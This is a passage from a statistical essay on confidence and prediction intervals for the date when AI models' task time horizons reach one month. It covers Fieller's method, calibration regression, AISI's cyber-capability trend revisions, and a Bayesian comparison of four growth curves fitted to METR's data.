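Fieller's formula divides by $1-g$, and $g$ reaches one when the slope is $t$ standard errors from zero. If the slope is any closer to zero, it can't be distinguished from zero at the chosen confidence level, and the interval has no late end. The seven-model slope is far from this limit, at 10.8 standard errors from zero. The slope for the five 2025 models alone is nearer the limit, at 5.9 standard errors from zero with $t = 3.18$. Their line crosses 167 hours in June 2027.

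| Five 2025 models | Early end | Late end |
|---|---|---|
| Delta method, 95% | May 2026 | July 2028 |
| Fieller, 95% | October 2026 | October 2029 |
| Fieller, 99% | June 2026 | more than three centuries away |
| Fieller, 99.5% | April 2026 | none |

At 99.5% the set also includes every date before early 2018, because the data can no longer rule out a falling line, which would have crossed 167 hours some time in the past. Von Luxburg and Franz call a set like this, which excludes only a stretch in the middle, exclusive unbounded. If the data also can't distinguish the line's height from the threshold at any date, the set includes every date. A forecaster who knows that no model reached the milestone before 2018 can discard the early part, but the set still has no latest date. The random-walk fit in the previous section gives an interval that is only just bounded at 95%, since at its slow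 end another five doublings would take nearly two centuries.

An unbounded interval is awkward to publish but informative, because it shows that the data are compatible with no growth, in which case the milestone never arrives. Franz (2007), in *Ratios*, describes a theorem of Gleser and Hwang that makes such intervals unavoidable. Any method that can only produce finite limits for a ratio, such as the delta method, can have coverage arbitrarily far from its stated level unless something rules out a denominator near zero.

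The percentile bootstrap is another, and with it the problem is easy to miss. Suppose 2% of the resampled lines slope downwards. These lines cross the 167-hour threshold at past dates, so a program that sorts the crossing dates puts them at the early end, although a falling trend is evidence that the milestone will come late or never. Both ends of the 95% interval still look reasonable. If the program instead counted these lines as "never", they would fill most of the top 2.5% and make the interval's late end much later. Hwang's proposed bootstrap avoids this by resampling the test ratio in Fieller's method instead of the date, then solving the same quadratic.

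In an example that Franz reworked from published measurements, the denominator was only just significantly different from zero. Fieller's method gave an upper limit of 498, while every other method he tried gave one below 10. In his simulations with 20 pairs of observations, Fieller's method and Hwang's bootstrap always had close to 95% coverage, but the delta method and the BCa bootstrap did only when the denominator was well away from zero.

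Franz recommends the simpler methods only when the denominator's standard error is less than a third of its value. For the five 2025 models it is 17%, which meets the rule, yet the late ends of the two methods' intervals still differ by 15 months. The rule is too lenient for these data because it suits a multiplier near 2, while five points need 3.18. Derumigny, Girard and Guyonvarch (2019), in *On the construction of confidence intervals for ratios of expectations*, also warn against relying on the delta method in small samples and propose an index for judging when it is reliable. They show that, under their general assumptions, confidence intervals for ratios with guaranteed coverage in finite samples exist only up to certain confidence levels.

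Even Fieller's method can have low coverage when results are published selectively. Its 95% coverage counts unbounded intervals that contain the true value as successes. Franz points out that if a researcher reports a ratio only when its interval is finite, the reported intervals can have coverage far below 95%. Forecasters are likely to do this without noticing, because they rarely publish a date from a series with no clear slope.

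### Regressing the date on the capability

A forecaster could avoid dividing by the slope altogether by fitting the line the other way round, with release date as the outcome and log horizon as the predictor. The fit then gives a date for any horizon directly. Statisticians have argued about this since the 1960s, mostly in connection with calibrating instruments. An engineer records an instrument's readings for known quantities and later has to work out an unknown quantity from a new reading. *A Dynamic Approach to Linear Statistical Calibration* (2014) traces the two methods to Eisenhart, who in 1939 fitted readings to known quantities and inverted the line, and Krutchkoff, who in 1967 fitted quantities to readings. Krutchkoff's simulations gave his method the smaller mean squared error throughout. (Many authors call his method inverse regression, but Parker and colleagues use that name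 for Eisenhart's.)

Krutchkoff's estimate is closer than the classical one to the average release date of the models in the sample. Its distance from that average is the classical distance multiplied by $R^2$, the share of the variation in log horizons that the line explains. For the seven models $R^2$ is 0.959, so 1,061 days become 1,018 and the crossing moves from late October to mid-September 2027. This six-week change is small, but the method always moves the date towards the average, and moves it further as the fit gets worse. If horizons had no relation to release dates, $R^2$ would be close to zero and the method would date every milestone, however distant, to about the average release date. Fieller's method would instead give an unbounded interval.

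The pull comes from an assumption about how the unknown date arises. *A Model-Based Approach to Climate Reconstruction Using Tree-Ring Data* (2015) shows that Krutchkoff's regression follows from the classical one if the known values are random draws from a normal distribution and the unknown value is another draw from the same distribution. This is reasonable for estimating the temperature of a missing year from tree rings, if that year was probably much like the others. A milestone that no model has reached is different, because its date must lie beyond the data.

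Hoadley had reached a similar conclusion in 1970 from a Bayesian analysis. *A Statistical Perspective on Inverse and Inverse Regression Problems* (2017) recounts his proof that Krutchkoff's estimate is the best one under squared error for a particular informative prior on the unknown value. A forecaster who regresses dates on horizons has therefore adopted a prior about the milestone date, probably without meaning to. Someone with reasons to expect an early date can express them as an explicit prior, which readers can dispute.

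Krutchkoff's critics also objected to his comparing the methods by mean squared error. Williams showed in 1969 that with normal errors the reciprocal of the estimated slope has infinite variance, so the classical estimate has infinite mean squared error and automatically loses the comparison. Parker and colleagues reply that this hardly matters in practice when the slope is many standard errors from zero. They also report that Berkson and Halperin found that, in large samples, Krutchkoff's method was better only close to the average of the data. *On the Choice of Regression in Linear Calibration* (1970), a comment on Krutchkoff's work, concluded that his result held only for small samples.

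Seven models are a small sample, so the criticism doesn't settle the matter here. Parker and colleagues' approximate bias formulas, applied to the seven-model series, put the classical date about 9 days too late on average and Krutchkoff's about 52 days too early. Both biases are smaller than the standard error of about 100 days, so neither is decisive. In their simulations with six readings and very noisy instruments, the classical delta-method intervals were more than twice as wide as Krutchkoff's at the ends of the range, though both covered the truth about 95% of the time. But every value they tested was inside the range of the calibration data, where the pull towards the centre does least harm. The 167-hour crossing is well outside the range of the seven-model series, at 1,061 days from its centre, compared with 361 days for the latest model.

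Fox (1991) described the early controversy as largely resolved, but Jensen and Ramirez (2013) called the debate long-standing and unresolved. For a milestone well beyond the data, the classical estimate with Fieller's interval is the safer choice, because with this method a weak trend produces a wide or unbounded interval instead of an earlier date.

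## From an interval on the trend to an interval on the event

Fieller's interval for the seven-model series, from late March 2027 to early October 2028, is a range for the date when the true trend line passes 167 hours. Forecast readers usually want to know when an AI model with a one-month horizon will appear, and the interval for that event is wider. The two intervals are easy to confuse, partly because some forecasting textbooks call a range for a future value a confidence interval, as Chatfield (1998) notes in *Prediction Intervals*. Kwa and colleagues, for example, call their range of mid-2028 to mid-2030 an "80% confidence interval for the release date" of such an AI, although each repetition behind it gives the date when a refitted line crosses the threshold.

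### The variance of the line and the variance of a new model

On a day $d$ days from the average release date, the estimated height of the line has variance

$$s^2\left(\frac1n + \frac{d^2}{\sum_j d_j^2}\right),$$

and the gap between a new model's log horizon and that estimate has variance

$$s^2\left(1 + \frac1n + \frac{d^2}{\sum_j d_j^2}\right).$$

The extra 1 is the new model's own scatter about the line, which more data can't reduce.

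In late October 2027, when the seven-model line reaches 167 hours, $d$ is 1,061 days. The standard error is 0.75 doublings for the line and 0.96 for a new model. The 95% confidence interval for the line on that day is 44 to 633 hours, and the 95% prediction interval for a model released that day is 30 to 920 hours.

Adding the same 1 to Fieller's formula gives an interval from January 2027 to December 2028, which is about 23 months long instead of 18. A model released at the start of the interval would have a 2.5% chance of reaching 167 hours, and one released at the end would have a 97.5% chance.

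Five extra months is a modest change because, with seven models, most of the uncertainty comes from the slope. The difference matters more in longer series. The table assumes that the extra models have the same spread of release dates and the same scatter as the original seven.

| Number of models | 95% interval for the line's crossing (months) | 95% interval allowing for a new model's scatter (months) |
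|---|---|---|
| 7 | 18 | 23 |
| 28 | 7 | 13 |
| 112 | 3 | 11 |
| Unlimited | 0 | 11 |

A forecaster who fitted a trend to 112 models and published its confidence interval would claim to know the date of the event to within three months, even though the scatter of individual models alone spreads that date over almost a year.

### The line, a new model and the first of many

Even the wider interval applies to a single model with a given release date. A milestone usually means the first model to reach a threshold, and each new release is another chance for a model to reach it early.

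Suppose the trend line is known exactly and each frontier model departs from it independently, with the seven-model scatter of 0.60 doublings, or about 83 days of progress. A model released 60 days before the line reaches the threshold then has a 23% chance of already reaching it, and one released 120 days before has a 7% chance. If a new model comes out every 60 days, there is a 30% chance that at least one reaches the threshold before the line does.

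| Days between frontier releases | Average date of the first crossing |
|---|---|
| 90 | 29 days after the line |
| 60 | 2 days after the line |
| 30 | 37 days before the line |
| 15 | 71 days before the line |

When releases are few, the wait for the next model offsets the advantage of having several attempts, but when there are many, one is likely to land well above the trend line. METR's January table lists ten models released between February and November 2025, or about one every 30 days, though several had shorter horizons than models already available.

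The advantage is smaller if models share their departures from the trend, since ten models with the same departure count as only one attempt. It is also smaller if the forecaster fitted the line to record-setting models, because the line then already follows the best of each group. Part of the scatter is measurement error, so the first model measured above 167 hours may have a true value below that.

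Chatfield points out that when a forecaster gives a separate 95% interval for each of several future values, the chance that at least one value falls outside its interval is much greater than 5%. For 12 models with independent misses, it would be 46%. When several new releases are checked against a trend, a single model outside its prediction interval is therefore weak evidence that the trend has changed.

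### Errors that neither interval includes

Both intervals assume that the growth rate is constant, which makes the trend a straight line on a log scale, and that the tasks represent the work people care about. In the caption to their sensitivity analysis, Kwa and colleagues describe trend changes and doubts about real-world validity as "responsible for the majority of our uncertainty".

METR's informal judgment gives some idea of how much wider a realistic range might be. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), METR is fairly confident in a rate of about one to four doublings a year, or a doubling time of roughly 90 to 365 days, compared with a bootstrap interval of 166 to 240 days. If the horizon grew at one to four doublings a year from o3's 110 minutes in April 2025, it would reach one month between late 2026 and late 2031.

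The same summary argues that growth is so steep that arrival dates are fairly robust even to large measurement errors. This is true if the error multiplies every horizon by the same factor. At a doubling time of 138 days, a tenfold error moves the date by only 15 months. But that is close to the full width of the line's 95% interval, and some plausible errors are as large. When Kwa and colleagues tried models on METR's own code, contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as its maintainers, and the AI results were in line with the contractors' times. If "one month of work" means a maintainer's month, the milestone is another 2.3 to 4.2 doublings away, or 320 to 575 days. For visual computer use, METR found horizons 40 to 100 times shorter than for software, a gap of two to two and a half years at the same growth rate. If horizons on real work also grow more slowly, adding a fixed delay will not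 correct the date.

Prediction intervals in other fields also tend to contain fewer future values than they should. *Calculating Interval Forecasts* (Chatfield, 1993) discusses why, and Chatfield's 1998 chapter lists the causes: errors that aren't normally distributed, other variables that must also be forecast, a wrong choice of equation, estimated parameters, and an underlying process that changes. The seven-model prediction interval accounts for only one of these, the estimated parameters. R-bloggers' *Prediction intervals too narrow* describes a 2002 study of a common family of time-series methods, in which intervals labelled 95% contained as few as 71% to 87% of the values held back for testing.

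Choosing the wrong equation can cause more forecast error than all the noise around it. Chatfield describes how the statistician David Draper examined ten econometric equations for the price of oil, all using data up to 1980. Their forecasts for 1990 often differed greatly, and none of their intervals contained the actual price. Draper attributed only about 20% of the total uncertainty to uncertainty about the future once an equation had been chosen, yet analysts normally report only that part. The corresponding remedy for AI trends is to combine several trend shapes, each with a weight.

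### Trend lines read as forecasts

Commentators often treat the crossing of METR's line as the arrival of a capability. Todd, in *The most important graph in AI right now*, reads dates from the trend and expects models to manage half of multi-month projects around late 2030. He gives no interval for that date, though he stresses that most valuable work doesn't consist of well-defined, hour-long tasks. A review of Kwa and colleagues' paper on the blog emptysqua.re presents the range as a forecast in which the trend suggests that frontier AIs will succeed at half of month-long tasks between 2027 and 2031. This range is wider than the paper's 80% interval, and the review attributes it to the trend line, but a reader could easily take it as the full range of plausible outcomes.

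These readings have some support from METR staff. In a comment on *METR: Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, a co-author of the paper wrote that the dates from the recent and long-run trends, 2027 and 2029–2030, "already roughly bracketed our uncertainty". This is hard to reconcile with the figure's caption, unless the co-author was using the difference between the two trends to represent future changes. Using two trends is better than using one, but the resulting range has no stated coverage.

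*Thoughts on extrapolating time horizons* separates the steps more clearly. It warns that METR's tasks are unusually well specified and easy to score, then gives the end of 2028 as a personal median for the automation of AI research. Readers can see that this date rests on judgment as well as on a fitted line.

### The UK institute's cyber trend

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, revised a trend of this kind, and new models then exceeded it. AISI measures horizons on cybersecurity tasks, such as finding and exploiting a weakness in a target system. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models up to October 2025, said that the length of cyber tasks models could complete was doubling roughly every eight months. AISI called this "an estimated upper bound" in the main text, meaning that the true doubling time could be shorter, but left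 that qualification out of the executive summary.

In February 2026 AISI estimated a doubling time of 4.7 months, down from eight months in its November estimate. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published in May, then reported that two newer models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, had substantially exceeded both trends. The two estimates don't measure quite the same thing. The chart in the first report goes back to early 2023, while the February fit starts with the reasoning models of late 2024 and uses a success rate of 80% instead of 50%. However, AISI says its November estimate was the same at both rates.

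The revision brings the projected date of an eight-hour 80% horizon forward by 16 months. AISI put Claude Sonnet 4.5's 80% horizon at 16 minutes. Reaching eight hours from there takes 4.9 doublings, which is 39 months at the November rate and 23 at the February rate. By May 2026, less than eight months after Sonnet 4.5 came out, Mythos Preview was completing all six of AISI's tasks of eight hours or more on every attempt. Its horizon is too poorly measured to date the eight-hour crossing exactly, because the suite has few long tasks and none longer than 12 hours.

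None of the published intervals covered this possibility. The shaded bands in AISI's chart come from 1,000 resamples of tasks and runs for each model, so they show how precisely AISI measured each horizon. They don't apply to the growth rate or to the next model. AISI gave no interval for either doubling time. The closest it came was reporting that the 4.7-month estimate stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months when any single model was left out, which it took as evidence that the trend did not depend on individual models.

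That range is narrower than a confidence interval would be, because removing one model changes the estimate by less than drawing a new set of models would. The jackknife formula converts such shifts into a standard error. For any series of five or more models, that error is at least 0.030 doublings a month, even if only the two extreme shifts are counted. The 95% interval for the doubling time is therefore at least as wide as 3.7 to 6.5 months, which is more than twice the width of AISI's range. This wider interval still accounts only for uncertainty in the fitted trend.

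Readers would also need to know how widely individual models scatter around the February line to judge whether the two new models were unusually good draws from the old trend or signs of a faster one. The published figures do not show this, and AISI leaves the question open. AISI had also described its curve as neither a future prediction nor a fixed law. The headline of Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* uses the word "projections", which AISI had avoided, though AISI's own statement that recent models "exceeded our previous trends" makes it easy to read the curve as one.

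### Letting the growth rate drift

A forecaster can allow for revisions like AISI's by letting the growth rate change at random after the last observation. Suppose that after $v$ years the rate has changed by an amount with variance $q^2v$. A small change $\delta$ at time $v$ alters the log horizon at a later time $u$ by $\delta(u-v)$, because it has had $u-v$ years to accumulate. Adding up the variances from every moment between now and $u$ gives

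$$\int_0^u q^2(u-v)^2\,dv = \frac{q^2u^3}{3}.$$

Dividing by the squared growth rate converts this into a variance for the date. If $r = q/b$ is the typical change in the rate over a year, as a share of the current rate, then

$$\operatorname{Var}(\text{date}) \approx \frac{s^2}{b^2}\left(1+\frac1n+\frac{d^2}{\sum_j d_j^2}\right) + \frac{r^2u^3}{3}.$$

For distant milestones, the error from an uncertain but constant slope grows in proportion to the distance. The error from drift grows with the distance to the power 1.5, so doubling the distance multiplies that error by 2.8. The table shows standard errors in days for the seven-model series, counting drift from November 2025.

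| Threshold | Line only | With a new model's scatter | Rate drifts 20% a year | Rate drifts 40% a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 hours | 79 | 114 | 125 | 153 |
| 167 hours | 103 | 132 | 173 | 260 |
| 2,000 hours | 148 | 169 | 301 | 527 |

Drift barely changes the standard error for a milestone one year away, but drift of 40% a year triples it for a milestone more than three years away. For the 167-hour horizon, two standard errors would then be about 17 months on each side. These figures are a little too small, because a rate that drifts in the future probably also drifted during the series, which makes the current rate less certain than the formula assumes. They also leave out the longer late tail of Fieller's interval.

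Seven models are too few to determine $r$, so the forecaster has to choose it. Recent experience suggests that 40% isn't extreme. AISI's February rate was 1.7 times its November rate, although the change of starting date may explain part of that. *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, by a METR employee, describes software forecasts that felt much too conservative within a month. The rate could also fall. *METR Time Horizons* attributes the recent fast pace to rising spending on reinforcement learning, in which models learn from their successes and failures on tasks, and expects a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, once that spending takes up a sizable fraction of computing budgets. A symmetric drift allows for either outcome.

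The best evidence on how forecast errors grow comes from older technologies. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, took cost data for 53 technologies, from transistors to beer, and repeatedly pretended to be at some past date. They estimated each technology's rate of improvement from its five most recent annual changes, forecast up to 20 years ahead and compared the forecasts with what happened, 6,391 times in all. They treated progress as a random walk with a constant drift. For a rate estimated from $m$ annual changes, the expected squared error $\tau$ years ahead, in units of the estimated yearly variance, is

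$$\frac{m-1}{m-3}\left(\tau+\frac{\tau^2}{m}\right).$$

The $\tau$ term comes from new shocks that accumulate, and the $\tau^2/m$ term comes from error in the estimated rate. The two are equal when the forecast horizon is as long as the period the data cover. The factor in front, which allows for the poorly estimated variance, is 2 when the data contain five changes.

This formula worked surprisingly well, and better still once Farmer and Lafond allowed neighbouring shocks to be correlated. Several technologies changed pace abruptly, but not often enough to make the forecasts useless. This is a reason not to assume a large drift in the growth rate, but it doesn't justify trusting the narrow interval around a line. Applying the same reasoning to the random-walk figures for the seven-model series puts the one-month horizon in mid-December 2027, with a standard error of about 440 days even with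 a constant underlying growth rate.

Farmer and Lafond also found that technologies that improve faster have larger shocks. AI horizons grow much faster than any technology in their data. Extrapolating their fitted relation to that growth rate gives a typical yearly shock of 1.9 doublings, compared with 1.5 from the random-walk fit to the seven models.

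## Moss's Bayesian fit of four growth curves to METR's data

Besides adding random drift, one can allow for a changing growth rate by fitting curved trends and checking how far their dates differ from the straight line's. Jonas Moss did this with four trend shapes in *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* (February 2026). His Bayesian method estimates milestone dates from passes and failures on tasks in a single fit, whereas METR first estimates horizons and then fits a line to them.

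### From task results to dates in one fit

Moss adapted a curve that educational testers have used since the 1960s. Raw exam scores depend on which questions happened to be on the exam, so testers estimate an ability for each student, along with a difficulty and a discrimination for each question. Discrimination is how sharply a question separates strong students from weak ones. Here the AI models are the students and METR's tasks are the questions. If model $i$ succeeds at task $j$ with probability $p_{ij}$, then

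$$\log\frac{p_{ij}}{1-p_{ij}} = k_j\,(\theta_i - \delta_j),$$

where $\theta_i$ is the model's ability, $\delta_j$ the task's difficulty and $k_j$ its discrimination. METR's logistic curve instead has a steepness that varies by model, and it treats all tasks of the same length as equally hard.

Two more equations connect difficulty to human time and ability to release date:

$$\delta_j = \mu + \lambda \log t_j + u_j , \qquad \theta_i = g(x_i) + v_i .$$

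Difficulty rises with the logarithm of the human time $t_j$, and the random term $u_j$ lets tasks of the same length differ in difficulty. Ability follows a trend $g$ over the release date $x_i$, and the random term $v_i$ lets models released on the same day differ in ability. A model has a 50% chance of success on a task of average difficulty for its length when $\theta_i = \mu + \lambda \log t$, so its log horizon is $(\theta_i - \mu)/\lambda$. If $g$ is a straight line with slope $g_1$, horizons grow exponentially and the doubling time is $\lambda \ln 2 / g_1$.

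The software estimates all these quantities together and produces 4,000 draws from the posterior. Each draw is a complete set of difficulties, abilities and trend parameters. Each draw gives a date for a threshold $T$, which is when its trend reaches $\mu + \lambda\log T$. The middle 95% of those dates is the credible interval.

The joint fit carries through errors that a two-stage fit loses. A least-squares line through already estimated horizons treats each one as exact, however wide its interval. METR's bootstrap covers task error but not the scatter of models, the t interval covers the scatter but not shared task error, and the joint fit covers both. Within each draw, a task has the same difficulty for every model, so a task that is unexpectedly hard is hard for all of them. Poorly measured models also have less influence on the trend in the joint fit.

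For exponential growth, Moss estimates a doubling time of 4.3 months (131 days), with a 95% credible interval of 3.7 to 5.1 months (about 113 to 155 days). METR's estimate for models since 2023 is also 131 days, with an interval of 107 to 161. The Bayesian interval is slightly narrower even though it allows for model scatter. One likely reason is that shared task error partly cancels in the joint fit. Another is that the fit has no term for task families, which tends to make an interval too narrow.

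The estimated random part of difficulty is large. A task one standard deviation harder than average for its length is as hard for AI as an average task 4.7 times as long, so a 10-minute task can be as hard as a typical 47-minute one. At two standard deviations, the factor is about 23.

The horizon also depends on the assumption that average difficulty rises linearly with log human time. Moss saw little curvature when he plotted the estimates. *BRIDGE* (2026) fitted the same kind of curve across several benchmarks and also found a linear relation, though its doubling time was longer, at about six months. But Fithian's flexible curve was almost flat between 2 and 30 minutes. A flat stretch of that length would be easy to miss by eye when tasks are as scattered as Moss found.

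### Four trend shapes with nearly equal scores

Moss tried four shapes for the trend in ability. The linear shape gives exponential growth in horizons, and the quadratic gives growth that keeps accelerating. The power law can make growth accelerate or slow, depending on its exponent, and the posterior favoured acceleration. The saturating shape is an S-curve with a ceiling on ability.

To compare them, Moss used the leave-one-out expected log predictive density, or ELPD-LOO. For each observation $y_i$, this score asks what probability the fit would have given to the actual outcome if it had seen all the data except that observation, $y_{-i}$. It then adds up the logarithms:

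$$\text{ELPD-LOO} = \sum_i \log p(y_i \mid y_{-i}) .$$

A higher score is better. An extra parameter raises the score only if it helps to predict outcomes that the fit hasn't seen, so a flexible curve doesn't score higher just by following the data more closely. In practice, analysts approximate the score by reweighting the posterior draws instead of refitting the model thousands of times.

The four curves' scores differ by at most about 6 points, or about 0.0015 points for each of the roughly 4,100 model-task pairs (18 models on 228 tasks). All four curves have a Brier score of 0.067. The Brier score is the average squared gap between the predicted probability and the outcome.

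The dates differ much more. The table gives posterior means and 95% credible intervals for the 50% horizon. Moss took the 125-year threshold from the AI Futures forecasts of automated coding.

| Trend shape | One month | 95% interval | 125 years | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | Sep 2028 | Mar 2028–May 2029 | Jul 2032 | Jun 2031–Oct 2033 |
| Quadratic | Nov 2027 | Mar 2027–Oct 2028 | Dec 2029 | Jul 2028–Mar 2032 |
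| Power law | Jan 2028 | May 2027–Jan 2029 | Jun 2030 | Dec 2028–Jan 2033 |

The table omits the saturating curve because it almost never reaches either threshold. That curve fits the past data as well as the others do, so the table shows only when models will reach the milestone if growth doesn't level off first.

For a one-month time horizon, the mean dates predicted by the linear and quadratic shapes are 10 months apart, which is less than the width of either interval. For a 125-year horizon they are 31 months apart, and the quadratic's mean is a year and a half before the linear interval begins. A forecast that reports only one shape therefore leaves out most of the disagreement about distant milestones.

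These intervals also appear to cover when the trend reaches a given time horizon, rather than when an actual model does. By a rough calculation from the centre of the data, uncertainty in the growth rate alone would spread the date when the linear trend reaches a one-month horizon over about 16 months. The table's interval is 14 months wide, which leaves no room for the scatter of individual models.

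### A month of 730 hours

Moss doesn't define a month, but his figures imply a calendar month of about 730 hours, not METR's working month of 167. Under the linear shape, he puts Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 80% horizon at 21.1 minutes for a task of average difficulty, and the trend reaches one month in February 2029, four years after the model's release. Four years at 4.3 months per doubling is 11.2 doublings, which turns 21.1 minutes into about 800 hours. The trend would reach a working month after only 8.9 doublings, in spring 2028.

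Lowering the threshold from 730 hours to METR's 167 removes 2.1 doublings, or about nine months. This moves the linear shape's date from September 2028 to around December 2027, close to the seven-model line's date of late October 2027. Without this adjustment, Moss's date looks much closer to Kwa and colleagues' mid-2029 than it is.

The 125-year threshold also seems to use calendar time. It is 1,500 times as long as a month, or 10.6 doublings, which is close to the 10.7 doublings that fit in the 46 months between the two linear crossings. For 125 working years, the linear date would also be about nine months earlier.

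### A singularity date that stayed at its prior

Moss also tried a curve with a finite-time singularity, in which ability goes to infinity on a particular date, $s$. The posterior for $s$ hardly differed from its prior.

Bayes' rule explains why. The posterior is proportional to the prior multiplied by the likelihood,

$$p(s \mid y) \propto p(s)\,p(y \mid s).$$

A curve that shoots up in 2035 and one that shoots up in 2045 can look almost identical up to 2025. If every date that the prior allows predicts the observed results about equally well, the likelihood is nearly flat and the posterior is almost the same as the prior. A credible interval for $s$ would then only restate the analyst's assumptions, though readers might take it for a finding.

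This is evidence neither for nor against a singularity. The data can rule out some dates, since models released in 2025 did not have infinite ability, but the prior presumably put little weight on dates that early.

### Treating human times as known

Moss warns that all his credible intervals are too narrow because he treated the human time for each task as known. The errors METR's March post found in those times have a standard deviation, in natural logarithms, of about 0.78 for a single human attempt and 1.05 for a researcher's estimate. The 4.7-fold spread in difficulty is 1.55 on the same scale. For tasks whose human time is only an estimate, error in that time could therefore account for nearly half of the variance attributed to difficulty.

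Such errors also flatten the fitted relation between time and difficulty, which makes the estimates of $\lambda$ too low and the doubling time too short. The effect on the doubling time is probably modest, since it was under 10% in ErnestScribbler's reanalysis.

Tomas Korenblit, a data science undergraduate, later used the individual human times in METR's public repository to add the missing layer to Moss's fit. Moss had suggested modelling these times with a Weibull distribution, which has a theoretical basis because it is usually interpreted as a failure rate. Korenblit found that the Weibull fitted worst, because the logarithms of real completion times have a long tail on the slow side, while the logarithm of a Weibull variable always has its long tail on the fast side. On the leave-one-out score, a heavy-tailed Student's t distribution for the log times scored 67 points higher than the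 log-normal and 122 higher than the Weibull. Gaps this large show that the score can clearly separate hypotheses when the data are informative about them.

### Older models and a bend in early 2024

METR's Thomas Kwa, first author of the 2025 paper, replied that METR has data back to GPT-2 in 2019. He guessed that a linear trend or a slightly accelerating power law would fit the whole period best and that the other shapes would fit badly. Moss refitted all four curves to the old and new suites combined, and the scores were even closer, within about 3 points. But the data bend visibly around the time of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and none of the smooth curves followed the bend well. Moss still prefers to use only the newer data, which start roughly at the bend.

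Korenblit fitted the broken line that Moss had wanted to try but skipped to save computing time. The break fell in early 2024, and the slope was more than seven times as steep afterwards. Korenblit called the evidence for the broken line over a single straight line "a lean, not a clear win".

A quadratic can approximate a single change of pace in 2024 only by accelerating throughout, so it keeps accelerating into the 2030s. A broken line fits the same change and then continues at its new, constant rate. The two may be hard to tell apart in the data, but they give very different forecasts for 125-year tasks.

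### The dispute over 80% horizons

Moss also claimed that METR's 80% horizons are too long by roughly a factor of ten. The argument depends on two meanings of 80% success. The typical horizon is the task length at which a model has an 80% chance of succeeding at a task of average difficulty for that length. The marginal horizon is the length at which it succeeds at 80% of randomly chosen tasks of that length. The marginal horizon is shorter because very hard tasks lower the average success rate more than easy ones raise it, though the two horizons coincide at 50% success.

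For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Moss estimates a typical 80% horizon of 21.1 minutes and a marginal one of 0.8 minutes, while METR originally reported about 15 minutes. The dates for one-month tasks also move later.

| Trend shape | Typical 80% horizon reaches one month | Marginal 80% horizon reaches one month |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | Feb 2029 (Jul 2028–Oct 2029) | Oct 2030 (Dec 2029–Oct 2031) |
| Quadratic | Feb 2028 (May 2027–Feb 2029) | Jan 2029 (Dec 2027–Aug 2030) |
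| Power law | Apr 2028 (Aug 2027–Jun 2029) | Jun 2029 (May 2028–Feb 2031) |

The shift is 20 months for the linear shape and 11 to 14 months for the accelerating ones. It is small for a 26-fold difference in horizon because a constant factor leaves the slope unchanged.

Moss had described METR's figure as a typical horizon. Kwa disagreed, pointing out that METR fits its curve to every attempt at every task, including hard ones, and never computes an average difficulty for a given length. METR reads the 80% point off the same curve that gives the 50% horizon. Barry, who wrote METR's March post, made the same argument. When a fit has no separate term for task difficulty, variation in difficulty makes its success curve shallower, so its 80% point should already be close to the marginal horizon. Moss accepted that he was wrong to call METR's approach typical, but he didn't accept that it is marginal,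 because a marginal horizon requires averaging explicitly over the random difficulties.

Barry had built a separate Bayesian version of the time-horizon fit, also using the marginal definition. Its 80% horizons for the strongest recent models were about twice METR's, whereas Moss's were lower than METR's. Barry suspected that Moss's spread in difficulty was too large because it included tasks whose human times were only estimated, which adds noise. Barry's fit handles those tasks separately and calculates horizons only for tasks that people have been timed completing.

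Moss's own estimates give another reason to doubt the factor of ten. If tasks differed only in difficulty, with his 4.7-fold spread, the 50% horizon would be about 5 times the marginal 80% horizon, by a normal approximation. METR's ratio for Claude Opus 4.5 is similar, at between 7 and 8 (320 minutes to about 42). But Moss's linear dates for the 50% and marginal 80% crossings are 25 months apart, which is 5.8 doublings, or a factor of about 56. Something other than difficulty must account for most of that gap. The most likely candidate is discrimination, which also varies by task in his fit. If discrimination is very low, the chance of success stays near 50% over a wide range of task lengths, which lowers the average. METR's 80% horizons may still be off by a factor of two, but the evidence for a factor of ten is weak.

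### Thousands of task results and at most 18 models

Moss had many thousands of results, about a thousand runs per model, but they came from few models. His data end with GPT-5.2 in December 2025, and METR's March post lists 18 models on the new suite up to that date. Each model gives the trend one data point, an ability and a release date, however many tasks it attempted.

Suppose individual models scatter about the true trend with variance $\tau^2$, and METR measures each log horizon with independent error of variance $\omega^2$. The variance of the growth rate is then

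$$\frac{\tau^2+\omega^2}{\sum_i d_i^2},$$

where $d_i$ is the distance of model $i$ from the average release date. More tasks reduce $\omega^2$ but leave $\tau^2$ unchanged. In the seven-model series, the residual standard deviation is 0.60 doublings. METR's intervals and the correlation of 0.38 between models' task errors suggest that about 0.38 of this is measurement error specific to each model, leaving 0.46 of real scatter (variances add, standard deviations don't). If METR had measured all seven horizons perfectly, the 95% interval for the doubling time would shrink only from 111–181 days to about 117–169.

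ELPD-LOO normally leaves out one task result at a time, which doesn't make up for having few models. Without GPT-5's result on one task, its results on the other 227 still determine its ability closely, so the prediction for the missing result barely depends on the shape of the trend. Near-equal scores are therefore weaker evidence than they seem that the shapes forecast equally well. A harder test is to leave out a whole model, or every model after some date, and predict the missing abilities from the trend.

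Adding a squared term to the straight-line fit for the seven-model series gives a growth rate that averages about 2.6 doublings a year and rises by 1.2 doublings a year each year. The 95% interval for that increase is −0.7 to 3.0, so the data are compatible with a slowdown, steady growth or rapid acceleration. The best-fitting quadratic reaches 167 hours in early November 2026, a year before the straight line does. The curve at the top of the interval reaches 167 hours in May 2026, while the one at the bottom peaks at about 18 hours.

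The quadratic necessarily fits the seven points more closely than the line, but it does slightly worse when each model is predicted from the other six. Its typical error is 1.1 doublings, compared with 1.0 for the line. Fitted without Claude Opus 4.5, the line predicts a horizon of 287 minutes for that model and the quadratic predicts 800, while METR measured 320. The quadratic is closer for the next model, Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. Fitted to all seven models, the line predicts about 7 hours and the quadratic about 13, while METR measured 12, with an interval of 5 to 66 hours that includes both predictions.

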